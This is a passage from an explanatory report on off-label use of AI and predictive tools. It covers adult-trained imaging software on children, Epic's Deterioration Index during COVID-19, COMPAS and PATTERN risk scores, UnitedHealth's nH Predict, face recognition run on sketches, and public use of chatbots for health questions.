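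Because the program flagged too many children, the team looked for a better threshold and calculated that 44.5 was the best value for the whole group. Their percentages translate into these numbers of children:

| | Threshold 15 | Threshold 44.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a finding whom the program flagged | 175 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Children with a finding whom it missed | 25 | 40 |
| False alarms among the 758 other children | 134 | about 58 |
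| Share of flags that were correct | 57% | about 73% |

The higher threshold spares 76 children a false alarm but misses 15 more who have something wrong, or about five false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the program's results are used. If a specialist reads every film anyway, a false alarm takes a minute or two to dismiss and a miss can be caught, so either setting may be acceptable. If a junior doctor at night relies on the program, missing 15 more children out of 200 is a serious drawback. The team didn't account for this difference, because they chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Agarwal and colleagues describe the new setting as supporting "safer" interpretation, but that holds only for someone who thinks a miss is less than five times as bad as a false alarm.

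The 44.5 cutoff will probably also work less well elsewhere. The team chose it using the same X-rays they then tested it on, so it suits those 958 children better than it will suit others. They left out children under two because their anatomy and illnesses differ so much, and these are the children on whom the program had failed in Korea. They also dropped 42 of the original 1,000 X-rays for poor quality, whereas a ward has to deal with whatever image it gets. Lunit is listed among the authors' affiliations, which is another reason for researchers with no link to the company to repeat the study.

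A second Korean study of the same product, included in the review by Laborie and colleagues, arrived at very different thresholds. It set one for each finding, all below the adult value of 15: 11 for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), 14 for consolidation and 6 for pleural effusion. The two results are compatible because the Freiburg figure covers all findings together, including an enlarged heart and a mass that widens the mediastinum (the space between the lungs), both of which the program often reported in children who didn't have them. Only two of the Freiburg children had a pneumothorax. But a hospital that applied the Freiburg threshold of 44.5 to every finding in children would be raising the threshold for pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, when the Korean study recommends lowering it.

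Even at the lower threshold, the program caught only 60% of the pneumothoraces in children aged two or under, up from half at the adult setting.

### Biopsies that carried over well

A tool trained on adults can also work almost as well on children. Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, tested a model that looks for coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, in microscope images of the gut lining. They trained it on biopsies from 8,421 adults, then ran it on biopsies from 708 consecutive patients aged 1 to 17 at hospitals in Edinburgh and Southampton, neither of which had supplied training data. The AUC was 99.1% in adults and 98.8% in children. The damage from gluten presumably looks much the same at any age, whereas a chest changes shape as it grows.

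Even here, the model was less sensitive in children than in adults, which the AUC does not show. At the standard cut-off of 50%, sensitivity was 89.3% in adults and 80.2% in children, so the model missed 17 of the 86 children with coeliac disease. At the adult rate it would have missed about nine. Part of the difference may be unrelated to age, because a panel in Edinburgh had settled each child's diagnosis with the help of blood tests and medical history, while the model analysed only the tissue.

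The researchers had a better solution than moving the cut-off. Before looking at any child's result, they divided the model's estimates into bands and treated anything from 10% up to 65% as uncertain. The estimates outside that band covered 604 of the 708 children and included no missed cases, so all 17 misses at the 50% cut-off were in the uncertain band. A pathologist who carefully rechecked the 104 children in that band could have caught every one. Because the team set the bands in advance, this result isn't circular in the way the Freiburg threshold is. The study still needs repeating, because only ten of the children with coeliac disease were five or younger and a company, Lyzeum, is again among the authors' affiliations.

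### Unusual positions and unfamiliar diseases

Labels mention age more often than any other limit, but it isn't always the one that matters. One of the two exceptions in the review by Laborie and colleagues is a commercial program that outlines organs in the head and neck so that radiotherapy can avoid them. It did equally well on adults and children who lay on their backs as usual. For patients scanned face down or rotated, some of its outlines barely overlapped the real organ, whatever the patient's age. A label that said "adults" would not have shown that adults lying face down were an untested group.

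*Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in MedGemma, a general medical model from Google that can comment on images. On a published test of 200 chest X-rays, it answered 84% of the questions correctly, against 77% for the best of three trainee radiologists. The reviewers, who work in Johannesburg, tried it on local patients. It spotted an object stuck in a child's gullet on an upright X-ray but missed the same object when the child was lying down and slightly turned. In a baby with a large collection of fluid around the heart, it reported a normal heart and clear lungs.

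It also described a child's tuberculosis as an unspecific shadow without naming the disease. It did the same with an adult from an area where tuberculosis is common, so where the patients lived, and therefore which diseases they were likely to have, may have mattered more than their age. These few selected cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

Even a tool built for children may not work equally well for all of them. CAD4Kids, which South African doctors and Dutch engineers developed to detect childhood pneumonia, had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80% at a large hospital, but its performance varied with several factors, including whether the child had been exposed to HIV. When researchers retrained the brain-outlining program mentioned above only on children's scans, it improved on children but got slightly worse on adults. Keeping some adult scans in the training data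 reduced that loss.

### How few products are labelled for children

Doctors who want to stay within the label when treating children have few AI tools to choose from. Laborie and colleagues report that six of the 196 radiology AI tools the FDA had authorised by 2022 were specifically for children. A later survey of 213 such products found four with a clear paediatric label. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covered all 952 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices as of November 2024, not only those for radiology, and found 42 with a stated age range that included patients under 18.

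Laborie and colleagues also cite another count, which gives 149 devices labelled for children in 2024. The totals probably differ because the two counts define a children's label differently. Zapotoczny and colleagues put 102 devices with general labels, such as "all ages", in a separate category, and adding those to the 42 gives 144. Of the 149 devices, 28 had been validated on groups that included children and 22 on adults only, while there was no information for the other 99. So using a tool on a six-year-old can be on-label even if nobody has shown that it works for children that age.

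For more than half of the devices on the FDA's list, the statement of what the device is for doesn't mention age. Manufacturers don't often add this information later. Zapotoczny and colleagues identified 372 companies with AI devices and found that only seven had later applied to extend a label to children.

Accidental off-label use is a risk with triage software too. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* gives the example of a hospital that treats adults and children and uses a program meant for adults to prioritise head scans with signs of bleeding. In 2022 the American College of Radiology publicly warned that triage tools trained on adults might rank an urgent finding in a child too low and delay the child's treatment.

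The warning is plausible given how adult tools perform at other tasks, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Laborie and colleagues found no original study of an adult triage tool used on children. Such a study would be worthwhile because triage errors are hard to notice afterwards. For example, if a radiologist eventually reads a child's scan and diagnoses it correctly, the report doesn't show that the child waited three hours longer than necessary. Several radiology societies have since jointly asked for safety ratings specific to children and continued monitoring after a product goes on sale, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnosis, Risk Stratification, and Prognosis of Neuroblastoma*.

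### Whether to use the tool anyway

The argument for off-label use is that refusing it often leaves a child with no tool. Paediatricians have long accepted this reasoning for other equipment. The American Academy of Pediatrics calls the off-label use of devices in children "common and often appropriate", even for devices in the highest risk class, in a policy statement that Chng, Tern and colleagues (2025) quote in *Ethical considerations in AI for child health*. The argument is strongest where specialists are scarce. Pneumonia remains a leading infectious cause of death in children under five. Most of these deaths occur in poorer countries, where some hospitals have only a general doctor to read chest X-rays, or nobody. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that repurposed adult tools could help until makers produce tools designed for children.

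Chng and colleagues reply that AI needs its own standards of evidence before anyone uses it on children, because it behaves unpredictably on patients who differ from those it was trained on. The first author is affiliated with a medical AI company in Singapore. They don't reject the older tradition of off-label prescribing, and the passages they quote from it already set standards of evidence. The FDA expects a doctor who departs from a label to rely on "firm scientific rationale", and the Academy's statement on drugs accepts off-label prescribing if sound evidence, expert judgement or published literature supports it. Running an adult program on a baby just because it is installed would not meet those standards either.

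Muringathuparambil and colleagues go further and want developers to design tools for children from the start instead of adapting adult ones. The pneumonia results give this some support. On one collection of children's X-rays, an adult program had an AUC of 0.74, while programs trained on children reached 0.91 to 0.99. Developers can still use adult data in training, which is helpful because few children's scans are available. In a test of organ outlining on CT, a model trained on adults and children together did as well on children as one trained on children alone.

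Health workers disagree about whether AI should be used off-label. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, some respondents thought that professionals should use AI only for its designed purpose, because that is the use most likely to have been evaluated. Others feared that such a rule would stifle innovation. One pointed to doctors who prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. The responses also included a suggestion that AI should have an approval route for off-label use, with safeguards such as an ethics review.

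The two sides are closer than they seem, at least for imaging. Testing a drug in children means giving it to them, but a hospital can test an X-ray program on films it already has, as the Freiburg team did with 16 months of them. "Evidence first" therefore doesn't have to mean waiting many years, and a hospital with a few hundred suitable films has little excuse for skipping the test. The objection is stronger for a small clinic with no digital archive and no specialist to supply the correct answers, which is also where the need is greatest. Such a clinic would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, preferably from a place with similar diseases and equipment. For children under two, however, several teams have already tested adult tools, and the results were mostly bad.

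The amount of evidence a tool needs should also depend on what its output leads to. Chng and colleagues describe a genetic test for embryos that an Australian fertility clinic introduced in 2019. The test didn't involve AI, but it failed in a familiar way, doing much worse in practice than in its validation studies. The clinic appears to have discarded embryos that it had wrongly classed as abnormal. Experts they cite would accept an unproven method for deciding which embryo to transfer first, but not for deciding which to throw away. Something similar applies to X-rays. A wrong flag that makes a doctor look at a child's film again can do only limited harm, but a wrong all-clear that sends the child home can do great harm, and a tool with poor sensitivity gives many false all-clears.

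If a doctor uses a device that nobody has evaluated in children, Chng and colleagues want the parents to know, and also the child if he or she is mature enough to understand. If the device has been evaluated in children, the doctor can be much more specific. The doctor could tell the parents of an eight-year-old in Freiburg that the program, at its adult setting, catches about 86% of abnormal films at that age and that more than four in ten of its flags are false alarms. The doctor would have to tell the parents of a one-year-old that in Korea the same program was wrong about roughly one child in four.

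## Predictive tools moved to new tasks and settings in hospitals, courts, insurance and policing

Most of the tests on children used stored scans. Other predictive tools have been put to new uses in scoring people who were waiting for a hospital bed, a sentence or an insurance decision.

### A hospital score in the first months of COVID-19

In March 2020 Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, expected at least three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It planned a field hospital on an indoor running track for stable patients who still needed hospital care, and needed a way to choose them. Two weeks before the planned opening, it settled on a risk score that its records software could already calculate, according to Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*.

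The score was the Deterioration Index from Epic Systems, one of the largest suppliers of electronic health records. Epic built it on more than 130,000 hospital stays at three organisations between 2012 and 2016. Every 15 minutes, the index combines a patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments into a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a greater risk that the patient will soon need an emergency team, resuscitation or intensive care, or will die. Singh, Valley and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) that they knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that the index worked in any group of patients, let alone in people with a disease unknown when Epic built it.

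Dozens of hospitals used the index anyway to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill, and many were still struggling to find out whether it could do so, according to KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'*, a summary of reporting by the news site STAT. Epic encouraged this use, in one case with an article titled *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients*. In May 2020, Epic (2020) reported that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients and that a study at six health systems had found it effective.

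Epic reported that at Parkview Health, 75% of hospitalised patients with a score in the middle zone eventually went to intensive care. This is less reassuring than the company seems to have thought, because with a rate that high, the zones probably no longer mean what they meant for ordinary patients. Parkview's doctors also used the score to choose patients for transfer to hospitals with free intensive-care beds.

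It is debatable whether any of this was off-label. Epic meant the index for hospital patients in general, which included those with COVID-19. The EU's AI Act counts promotional material as evidence of the intended purpose, and under that approach Epic's own articles would have brought this use within the intended purpose. But these patients were still an untested population. The field hospital would also have given the index a new task, because Epic had designed it to find patients who were getting worse, and Michigan wanted to find patients who could safely go somewhere with less care.

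Singh and colleagues tested both uses at Michigan. The hospital had been calculating the index for every inpatient since late 2018 without using it in any clinical protocol, so the team could compare the scores with the outcomes of 392 COVID-19 patients admitted between March and May 2020. Of these, 103 deteriorated, meaning they needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The AUC was 0.79. At a threshold of 68.8, the index flagged about 54 patients, of whom about 40 (74%) deteriorated. It missed about 63 others who did, so it caught only 39% of all deteriorations. The median warning time was 24 hours, but for a quarter of the patients it was less than an hour and a half.

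The index did much worse at choosing patients for the field hospital. Among the 286 people who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated, the AUC was 0.65. Patients whose score had never gone above 37.9 had a 90% chance of staying out of danger, only nine percentage points higher than the 81% for the whole group. Performance dropped partly because the sickest and healthiest patients had already left the group, and the rest were harder to rank. But a doctor deciding whom to move would have had to choose from that same group.

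Singh, who chaired the committee that oversaw such tools at Michigan, told Reuter, "Is that enough to make a decision on? We didn't think so." He said the hospital would have considered using the threshold if patients had far exceeded its capacity, but they never did.

### Where later tests supported the new use

The index has held up fairly well at its original task in COVID-19 patients. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, another Michigan team compared the index with its own model, PICTURE. The team had trained PICTURE on patients from before the pandemic and tested it separately on patients with and without COVID-19, as a careful team would. The index had an AUC of 0.80 in both groups, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic's own figure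 for ordinary patients at three sites was also 0.80.

Patel and colleagues also include a less favorable study, of 500 COVID-19 patients, with an AUC of only 0.63. Some of the variation between studies may come from whether researchers judge each score separately or judge once per hospital stay whether the index ever gave a warning. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, examined more than five million scores for 13,737 patients and found acceptable performance by the first method but poor performance by the second. The second method seems closer to what matters on a ward, because nurses and doctors respond to a warning about a patient.

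Researchers also built a COVID-19 version on top of Epic's index, because the original was not designed to predict the breathing failure typical of the disease. *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index*, which describes the new version, appeared in December 2023, long after the first wave of patients who might have benefited.

Epic's sepsis model is often mentioned together with the Deterioration Index, but it failed at the task it was built for. Hospitals used it as intended, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in their patients. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Patel and colleagues pooled results from outside researchers covering 922,754 patients and got 0.65. At the University of Michigan, the AUC was 0.63, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

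At the same university, one tool matched its maker's figure on a population it hadn't been tested on, while the sepsis tool fell well short of its maker's figure at its intended job. Restricting the sepsis tool to its labeled use would have changed nothing for patients, because the hospital was already using it that way. A local test before the hospital switched on the alerts could have exposed the problem. Results also varied widely within a single network of nine hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72, so a good result at one would have been weak evidence about the others.

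Patel and colleagues also include tests of other Epic models on groups that differ from ordinary inpatients. These are the AUCs they collected:

| Epic model | Epic's own figure | Broad group of patients | Special group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.80 (Michigan inpatients without COVID-19) | 0.80 (Michigan inpatients with COVID-19) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.72 to 0.76 (three Duke hospitals) | 0.51 (patients on antibiotic drips outside hospital) |
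| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.82 (adults aged 65 and over) | 0.73 (adults with metastatic cancer) |

At three hospitals near Duke University, the readmission model performed as well as Epic reported. But it was no better than guessing for 467 patients who went home with intravenous antibiotics. The study of those patients was small, though even the top of its margin of error was only 0.58. The weaker result in metastatic cancer is less surprising, because those patients are all seriously ill and so harder to rank, but an oncologist who trusted the figure of 0.89 would still be misled.

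Epic has since released second versions of several models that hospitals can retrain on their own records. It recommends retraining the sepsis model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits, which is probably more than a small hospital sees in a year. When Patel and colleagues finished their review, outside researchers had published only one test of any of the new versions.

### Risk scores at sentencing and in prison releases

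COMPAS, from the US company Northpointe (now Equivant), estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole. In Wisconsin, the Department of Corrections also put the scores into presentence reports, which give a judge background on the defendant.

Eric Loomis, one such defendant, pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales. His presentence report included a warning that the scores were not intended for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless listed the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

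In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The judge had given other reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and not as the determining factor. It also ordered written cautions in every presentence report that contains a score:

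- The company treats the way it weighs the factors as a trade secret.
- The scores describe groups of similar offenders and cannot single out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular monitoring and adjustment.
- Its developers intended it for corrections departments and did not develop it for sentencing.

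With the last caution, the court in effect recognised the use as off-label, but it permitted that use within limits. Those limits are hard to apply. Judges may still consult the score when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and for someone facing prison, a "no" is very close to a decision to imprison. The cautions also don't include the size of the errors, so a judge who takes the cautions seriously can't tell how far to discount a score.

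Accuracy on the original task is modest too. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending about 65% of the time for defendants in Florida, roughly as often as untrained people recruited online. Even a more accurate score would not be enough to set a sentence, which also depends on how serious the crime was. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to review the Loomis decision.

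The federal prison system repurposed its own risk score much more quickly. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Department of Justice to develop a risk assessment for matching prisoners with rehabilitation programmes and deciding who could use credits from those programmes to leave prison earlier. The result was PATTERN, which estimates the chance that someone will be arrested again or return to custody within three years of release. On 26 March 2020, with COVID-19 spreading in prisons, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to move more prisoners to home confinement. His memorandum listed PATTERN scores among the factors to weigh, along with age, health, conduct in prison and the crime itself. Prisoners who scored above the minimum level would not get priority.

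This use departed less from the tool's intended purpose than the one in Wisconsin, because the Act already linked low scores to earlier transfer out of prison. But PATTERN predicts what people do in the three years after release. The Bureau had to judge what they would do under supervision at home, and weigh that against the danger of keeping them in a crowded prison during an epidemic. A sick 70-year-old with a "low" score instead of a "minimum" one could lose priority because of a difference that nobody had tested for this purpose.

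By August 2022, more than 11,000 people had been sent home and 442 had returned to prison, only 17 of them for new crimes, according to Bureau figures reported by NPR. In 2023 the Department of Justice issued a rule that allowed people to stay at home after the emergency ended. The low number of returns supports the policy, but it is weak evidence for the score. The Bureau chose people by several criteria at once, and those with higher scores mostly stayed in prison, so the figures can't show whether the cut-off kept dangerous people there or thousands who would have done just as well at home.

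### A forecast of recovery and the end of insurance cover

Many Americans over 65 get their Medicare benefits through a private insurer, an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. Some of them need weeks of rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, has used a subsidiary, naviHealth, to manage this care since July 2019, and naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict. The company changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

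nH Predict compares a patient with similar patients from the past. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a "care support tool" that estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain and how much help they will need afterwards. Families and staff can then arrange home care or order safety equipment in good time. That is a sensible use for a forecast, and a wrong one costs fairly little.

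The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in November 2023, allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. Ten patients or their families say the patients still needed rehabilitation when the company stopped covering it, which left them to pay for it themselves or go without, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

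UnitedHealth Group denies this. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator is unsure whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. The company acknowledges that coordinators use the forecast to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to stay, but says they choose the final dates themselves.

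That admission matters even if the rest of the company's account is true. Coverage can end at a review, so the forecast affects how often and how early a patient faces that risk. The forecast is also poorly suited to anything beyond scheduling. If nH Predict estimates a typical stay of 17 days and is perfectly accurate, roughly half of similar patients will need more than 17. Medicare's test is whether this particular patient needs daily skilled care that is practical only in a skilled nursing facility. That can't be determined from an average for similar patients, however good the data, so this is another case of a predicted quantity being used in place of the one that matters.

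*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has the best public numbers on UnitedHealthcare's refusals. The insurer refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the refusal rate in 2022 was nine times the rate in 2019. The staff also found a presentation from January 2022 in which a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital, a use that goes beyond planning a discharge. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators have not used the program for any part of the advance review of such requests since May 2023, which implies that they did before then.

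It isn't clear that nH Predict caused the rise in refusals. UnitedHealthcare was introducing other automated tools in the same years, and tests of one of them had also led to more refusals, which an internal committee attributed to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. The Senate figures cover requests made before a patient enters a facility, whereas the company mainly uses nH Predict for patients already there. The subcommittee's staff called the data troubling whether software or human discretion drove the decisions, and did not say which it was.

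In September 2026, posts on social media presented the lawsuit as new and said the program had a 90% error rate, as Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The complaint bases that figure on refusals that were reversed after patients appealed. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the forecasts are wrong.

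The lawsuit over nH Predict may never establish how accurate its forecasts are. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed, on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs access to documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, how it rewarded staff, and whether it designed the program to replace doctors' judgement. The company does not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code. A trial would therefore examine who made the decisions more than the quality of the forecasts.

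No court has yet ruled on the central allegation. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the insurance rates it had filed with regulators. The plaintiffs argued in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that it was too late to do so. Under the schedule that Elkins (2026) set in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and a trial could start around 6 December 2027.

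Off-label use is unusually hard to identify in this case because one corporate group both supplies and uses the tool. A manufacturer can object when a hospital departs from its instructions, but here the company accused of ignoring the tool's purpose is also the one that stated that purpose, in a document written for its defence.

### Sketches and edited photographs in face recognition

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and searches a database, often of police mugshots, for faces with similar numbers. Developers train and test it on photographs of real people, but police often have only a blurred frame from a security camera or a witness's description.

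Clare Garvie's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), a report from Georgetown University's law school, describes what some US police departments did when they had no good photograph of a suspect to run through face recognition software. In 2017 New York detectives had a poor image of a man stealing beer from a pharmacy, and the software found no useful match. One of them thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked a man from the results, and police arrested him. New York officers also edited photographs before searching, for example by pasting a closed mouth from another person's picture over an open one. Several departments elsewhere allowed searches with an artist's sketch.

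The software will return a list of candidates for nearly any image that resembles a face, which makes the practice tempting. But a sketch is an artist's drawing of what a witness remembered, and a pasted mouth comes from someone else's face, so the scores no longer measure the similarity between two photographs of one person. In an academic test that Garvie cites, a program searching with sketches included the right person among its top 200 candidates only about one time in 20. A detective with such a list would usually be choosing among 200 wrong people, some of whom would look convincingly like the sketch because the program had selected them for their resemblance to it.

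Departments typically answer that a match is only a lead and that officers need other evidence before an arrest. That requirement is a safeguard if the other evidence is independent, but a much weaker one if officers then show the candidate's photograph to the witness who described the face, because the software has found someone who fits that description. There seems to be no public count of arrests that began with a sketch or an edited image, so it is hard to say how often the safeguard has failed.

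Washington State has since addressed the problem in a 2020 law, which forbids police to use face recognition to identify someone from a sketch or other manually produced image. It also forbids them to alter an image substantially in ways that don't fit the provider's intended use and training of the software. This second rule makes it unlawful in itself to depart from the maker's purpose, whereas US law does not forbid doctors to prescribe drugs off-label. The rule depends on providers stating clearly which alterations they have tested.

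### How an old score reaches a new decision

In nearly all these cases, the organisation already had the score or the software. Michigan's records system was calculating the Deterioration Index every 15 minutes, Wisconsin's corrections staff already had COMPAS, and the Bureau of Prisons had recently started using PATTERN. The new use required no purchase, so it avoided the questions a purchase usually prompts. Singh told Reuter that in the short term his hospital "had to go with the score we had".

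In the spring of 2020, urgent decisions about patients and prisoners came up for which nobody had a tested tool. That was a strong excuse for off-label use, since choosing without any score would have carried risks too. Insurers, however, are always under pressure to spend less, and the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found this pressure at UnitedHealthcare's competitors as well. CVS introduced an AI program in 2021 to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities and at first expected to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months, it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. An insurer in that position has time to test a tool before using it on patients, but also a financial reason not to look too hard for patients the tool harms.

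Some hospitals chose not to use untested scores. UC San Francisco Health, Duke Health and Dignity Health told MedCity News, which published Reuter's investigation, that they had used no predictive models in their pandemic response. Erich Huang of Duke doubted that a model suited to one month's conditions would still work the next month. Other hospitals wanted evidence that a model worked before relying on it. KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests the Value of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes plans for a four-to-six-week trial in which only some patients' doctors, chosen at random, would receive a model's alerts.

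Usually no one was responsible for checking these tools. MedCity News contacted 80 hospitals in early 2021 and 26 replied, of which 12 had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their response to COVID-19. The FDA had cleared none of the models these hospitals built themselves, and most of the tools from outside had not had any regulatory review either. Most of the hospitals did not tell patients that a model was used in their care. With so few replies, the true proportions are uncertain, and hospitals with something to hide may have been less likely to answer.

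*Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit* (Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues, 2018) listed 20 relevant questions more than a year before the pandemic, with contributors from British regulators and research bodies. The questions cover whether a tool's data represent the situation in which people will use it, whether its results hold beyond the place where it was developed, and what evidence shows that it works in the proposed setting. But publishing them didn't oblige anyone to answer them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court raised similar points about COMPAS and required officials to print them in each report, but it didn't require anyone to carry out the missing validation.

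Michigan could check its score because a committee was responsible for doing so and the score had already run silently for more than a year. By late May 2020 the team had 103 patients who had deteriorated, just above the minimum of 100 that statisticians suggest for a local validation. Prisons and courts can't check theirs that quickly, because a score that predicts arrests over three years takes at least three years to test. Barr could not have waited that long in 2020, but he could have had the Bureau also send home some prisoners just above the cut-off, perhaps by lottery among those most at risk from the virus. Their records would by now show whether the cut-off was in the right place.

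## General-purpose chatbots used for diagnosis, therapy and legal advice

A hospital that uses an existing risk score for a new purpose usually employs someone who could test it first. But a chatbot user can go from planning dinner to asking about chest pain in the next message, without buying anything or consulting anyone.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

The largest counts come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In January, over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which based the figure on an analysis of de-identified conversations. By July the number had passed 300 million, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Another OpenAI report, cited by Smithsonian Magazine, counted more than 40 million people a day and put health care at over 5% of all messages. If the January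 and daily counts are comparable, a typical person in this group asks on one or two days a week.

OpenAI decides what counts as a health question in these figures, and the category is wide. It covers workout plans and insurance choices as well as symptoms, so the totals don't show how many people want a diagnosis. Surveys offer a check from outside the company. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite some in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of general-purpose model behind a chatbot.)

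The weekly totals also don't separate patients from doctors and nurses who enter a patient's details through a personal account. Use without an employer's approval is hard to count because the employer has no record of it and the user has a reason not to mention it.

### What the makers' health products are for

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI opened it to a small group of early users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The company also gave it something close to a medical label, which listed intended uses, including understanding test results, preparing for appointments and comparing insurance options, and stated that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

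Someone who asks why their cholesterol has gone up is therefore using the product as its maker intends, and someone who asks whether they have heart disease is using it off-label. In practice the two questions are hard to separate. OpenAI also worked with physicians on "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which makes advice on urgency part of the stated purpose. But urgency depends on what might be wrong, so a chatbot can't sensibly tell a man with chest pain how soon to see a doctor without considering a heart attack, which is much of what diagnosing him would involve.

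Among people with access to ChatGPT's separate space for health, more than 70% of health conversations took place in ordinary ChatGPT. When OpenAI opened the product to adults across the United States in July, under the name Health in ChatGPT, it let the chatbot use a person's connected records in any conversation, with their permission. Users can no longer clearly see where the health product begins and ends, so whether a use is off-label depends on how they phrase the question.

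OpenAI also sells a product for medical staff, ChatGPT for Healthcare. In November 2026 it added agents that can operate other healthcare software. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* says the update also improved clinical answers. A doctor who asks a clinical question may therefore be using ChatGPT on-label at work and off-label on a personal account, even if both versions give the same answer.

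### Good answers that users could not get or use

Bean and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the best course of action for each on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person in each situation should consider. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search. Each group gave 600 responses.

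The models did very well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario. People who used the same models did badly:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

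The middle row shows the stage at which relevant conditions were lost. On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the model never named a relevant condition in conversation, although it could do so from the full scenario. At least another 34 points were lost because the participant did not pass on a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Command R+, which did worst alone, did slightly better than the other models in conversation, though the differences there are small enough to be due to chance.

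People using a web search were better at naming conditions than people using a chatbot, with 1.76 times the odds of success. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do. Around 43% of all participants picked the course of action the doctors had agreed on, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this question, so they were much weaker at judging urgency than at naming diseases.

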